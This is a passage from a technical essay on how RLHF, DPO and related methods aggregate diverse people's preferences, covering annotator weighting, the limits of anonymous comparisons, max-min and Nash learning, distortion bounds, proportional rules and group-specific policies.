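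A compromise can also win when few people value it highly. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have an average value of 1, compared with 1.33 for both short and long ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of the votes against either alternative, so DPO favors them.

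In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe this effect as another set of implicit weights. They assume that people value the same features of a response differently and that feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted Bradley-Terry model then reflects a weighted average of people's values, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. This variance is 0.25 for an indifferent person and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99 percent of the time. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight, even if the developer weights everyone equally in the loss.

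The people who care most keep some influence in the limit, contrary to Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that they are ignored. For strong preferences, the weight falls in inverse proportion to strength, so the product of weight and strength levels off instead of disappearing. If the typical gap in value between two responses is 1 for one person and 10 for another, the second person has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fitted model, compared with 10 times in a true average of values.

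### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

A better loss can't solve this problem if the data are anonymous. Suppose two thirds of people pick a brief response over a long one 70 percent of the time, and the other third pick it 10 percent of the time. The brief response then wins half of all votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group values the brief response 0.85 more than the long one and the smaller group values it 2.20 less, so on average people value the long response 0.17 more.

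With the two responses exchanged, two thirds of people pick the long one 70 percent of the time, and one third pick it 10 percent of the time. The votes again split evenly, but the brief response now has the higher average value. With one anonymous vote per person, the two populations produce identical data, so no algorithm can determine which response has the higher average value.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any continuous model of choice, as long as there are at least two types of people and two responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators and a perfectly representative dataset.

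Knowing which votes came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations in the example. If each person judged the pair three times independently, 23 percent of the first population and 26 percent of the second would pick the brief response every time. Two judgments each wouldn't be enough, because the same share of each population would pick it both times.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments from the same person to estimate how much values vary, then correct DPO for that variation. In a small simulated task with three types of users, the correction moved the model closer to the one that maximizes average value. The corrected method would still produce a tie in the example above.

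If every type of person votes on each pair, developers can recover the average exactly by comparing how often the votes are unanimous for each response. Suppose a panel contains two people from the larger group in the first population and one from the smaller. All three pick the brief response with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.1$, or 4.9 percent, and all three pick the long one with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 8.1 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is −0.50, which is the sum of the three people's value gaps. Dividing by three gives the average, −0.17.

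This method discards the 87 percent of panels that disagree. Shirali and colleagues consider losses of this kind that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them. They prove that with more than three types of people, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must also discard panels that disagree. In a test with simulated users who had different preferences about response length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To build the dataset, the researchers redrew the three types' votes on each pair until the votes agreed, which is easy with simulated users but not with people. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

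### Average value or the worst-off group

Shirali and colleagues argue that a rule that combines people's values for each response must be an affine function of them, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so if someone's values for all responses rose by 5, their choices would stay the same. A rule whose ranking changed after such a shift would depend on something the data can't show, and under mild conditions only affine rules avoid this.

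Their argument excludes max-min rules, which choose the response that is best for the worst-off group. In the earlier table, $y_3$ wins under such a rule because neither group values it below 4. If all of group A's values rise by 5, the winner becomes $y_2$, with a minimum of 6. If all of group B's values rise by 10 instead, the winner becomes $y_1$, also with a minimum of 6. Neither shift would change any votes, and $y_2$ has the highest average value in all three cases.

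An affine rule still allows any weights on people, including the population weights of earlier sections. Shirali and colleagues favor equal weights, but say the choice is a social and policy question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Averaging the estimated values is also questionable because it would give careful annotators more influence, much as reliability weighting does. The Bradley-Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, so an attentive annotator who always picks the slightly better response appears to care a great deal, while a distracted one appears indifferent.

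The case for max-min rules is that a good average can hide serious harm to a small group. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed such a rule for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They learn a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and look for the model that maximizes

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In a small experiment, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text, and the trained model produced text that was both. This is encouraging, but the two aims don't conflict, since a short text can be positive. The experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group makes the text worse for another.

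Small minorities also supply little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the experiment with minorities of different sizes. The method brought a minority's results close to the majority's only when the minority's share reached about 20 percent, because a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate. They let all groups share part of the reward model, so that less of the minority's model depends on its own data. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent.

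A max-min rule can avoid arbitrary shifts by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, since a constant added to all of a group's values cancels out. Shirali and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such a rule, because the rule also uses the values of other responses. If the reference model gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ equally often, a mixture of 58 percent $y_1$ and 42 percent $y_2$ gives both groups a gain of 0.21, the highest the worse-off group can have. The best mixture would be the same if group A were 1 percent of the population, so a very small group can have as much power as a large one.

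The reference model then matters as much as anyone's preferences. When only two responses are available and two groups disagree about which is better, any move away from the reference model makes one group worse off, so this version of the rule would leave the offensive response as common as it was before training.

### How much average value a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a trained model can fall below the best possible average value for a population. They treat a model as a policy, which is a rule for how often to give each response. For each population, they divide the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve by the average value of the trained policy. Distortion is this ratio in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy always matches the best allowed one, and a distortion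 of 2 means people may get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

In their model, each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the person's value. The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably people pick what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, the letter used above for the penalty.) If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

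$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

Their proof uses a population whose votes split evenly between every pair of responses. With $\kappa = 5$, for example, 2.5 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group nearly always votes for the special response, and the rest vote almost at random, which produces the ties. The special response therefore can't be identified from the votes, even though its average value is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times the others' 0.0098.

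Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, which may mix several responses. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. The table shows the guarantees with unlimited data and no limit on how far the model can move from the reference.

| $\kappa$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
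|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\kappa$, the worst case for RLHF lies between about $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$. Noise in people's choices helps because it shows how strong their preferences are. A person who sometimes picks the response they like less probably values the two similarly, whereas one who never does could care a little or a lot about the difference. Noise also helps in Shirali and colleagues' example, where, with equal sampling, halving every value gap in the choice model makes $y_2$, the response with the highest average value, rank first again.

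The difference between the methods grows when the model has to stay close to the reference model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can increase exponentially with $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with a response that is very common in the preference data but that the reference model almost never writes. The trained model can't use this response much, so training has to favor one of two others, whose scores mostly reflect how often each was preferred to the common one. The worse of the two can score higher because a tiny minority loves it. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

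Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. When the preference data come from the reference model, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible rate. The paper's summary describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These results favor collecting comparisons of a model's own responses over reusing a dataset of other models' responses.

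Gölz and colleagues assume that every user gives the same number of comparisons, so their analysis doesn't cover prolific annotators. If the numbers vary and every comparison counts equally, the guarantee they prove for Nash learning applies to average satisfaction over comparisons instead of over people. In Anthropic's early data, the satisfaction of about 20 people would make up four fifths of that average. Weighting annotators equally would restore the guarantee for the average annotator, but wouldn't lower the distortion.

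### What each repair treats as fair

The proposed repairs change different parts of the count. Procaccia and colleagues give a response less weight the more similar it is to others in the data. Without this adjustment, near-copies of $y_3$ could raise its sampling share from 2 to 4 percent and change the winner, although they add almost no information about what people want. In a test on one prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed a standard reward model much more than one trained with these weights.

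This method treats every distinct kind of response as an equal opponent. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are equally distinct, each has a third of the weight however many copies of it there are. The result is stable, but the winner is $y_1$, not the response with the highest average value. The method also requires a measure of similarity, and people could disagree about whether two refusals with different tones are copies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) deals with duplicates differently, by proving distortion bounds that depend on the number of features of a response instead of the number of responses.

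Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose training on the majority's choice for each pair, as in the first section's last example. Every win rate then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's score depends on how many rivals it beats and not on its margins of victory. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. A response that beats every rival, as $y_2$ does in the table of values, is called a Condorcet winner. It always comes first, and changing the sampling shares can't displace it.

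Here fairness means majority rule in every contest, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain RLHF's success, because most comparisons have only one annotator and their labels are already 0 or 1. But one annotator's vote can differ from the majority's. A response that 55 percent of people prefer to each of nine rivals would win all nine single-vote contests only about 0.5 percent of the time.

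Aouad and colleagues also use majority rule, but as a way to find the average. They replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one that only checks whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. If people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average value. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, their method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The symmetry assumption fails for the offensive response, because a few people object to it very strongly and nobody favors it as strongly.

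Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. If two responses have 50.1 and 49.9 percent support, RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty for leaving the reference model always give the first. With two responses, DPO already makes the trained model's probabilities equal the vote shares if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives both equally often. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the majority's lead, as the first section showed.

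The purest proportional rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favorite response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate by misreporting their preferences. But pairwise votes don't contain enough information to apply it. If half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair is tied and b is nobody's favorite. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, but then a is nobody's favorite.

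Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which first-choice shares are consistent with the votes. For instance, a response's supporters vote for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. The method guarantees each response at least some fraction of its supporters' share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Developers can adjust a setting to make the method more likely to choose the Condorcet winner, but this makes it less proportional.

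The next table applies the rules to the earlier examples, with all responses equally distinct and equally sampled. The max-min row uses the values as stated and requires a single response.

| Rule | What counts equally | Offensive or plain | Summary length | $y_1$, $y_2$ or $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, DPO | Each sampled comparison | Offensive | Medium | $y_1$ |
| Discounting near-copies | Each distinct alternative | Offensive | Medium | $y_1$ |
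| Majority labels | Each pairwise contest | Offensive | Medium | $y_2$ |
| Proportional to first choices | Each person's favorite | Offensive 90% of the time | A third each | $y_1$ and $y_2$ half each |
| Average value | Each unit of value | Plain | Short or long | $y_2$ |
| Max-min | Each group's claim to a minimum | Plain | Medium | $y_3$ |

All six rules can give every person the same weight, but only the last two avoid the offensive response. Both need information that anonymous votes don't provide, so a developer who wants to protect a minority with strong objections has to record who made each comparison or ask people directly how much they care.

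### Different policies for different groups

All these rules give everyone the same policy, which limits how well any of them can do. Suppose half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any single policy then averages one half across users. A model that knows which group a user belongs to can give everyone their preferred response and average 1.

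*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that depends on group membership, and it gives every listed group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response and the model is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

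Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure satisfaction. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are far from the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among chatbot responses.

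Small groups remain harder to serve. The error in the guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so reaching the same error for a group that makes up 2 percent of users takes a dataset about ten times as large as for one that makes up 20 percent. The model also needs information about a user's groups when it responds, and the guarantee covers only the groups the developer listed.
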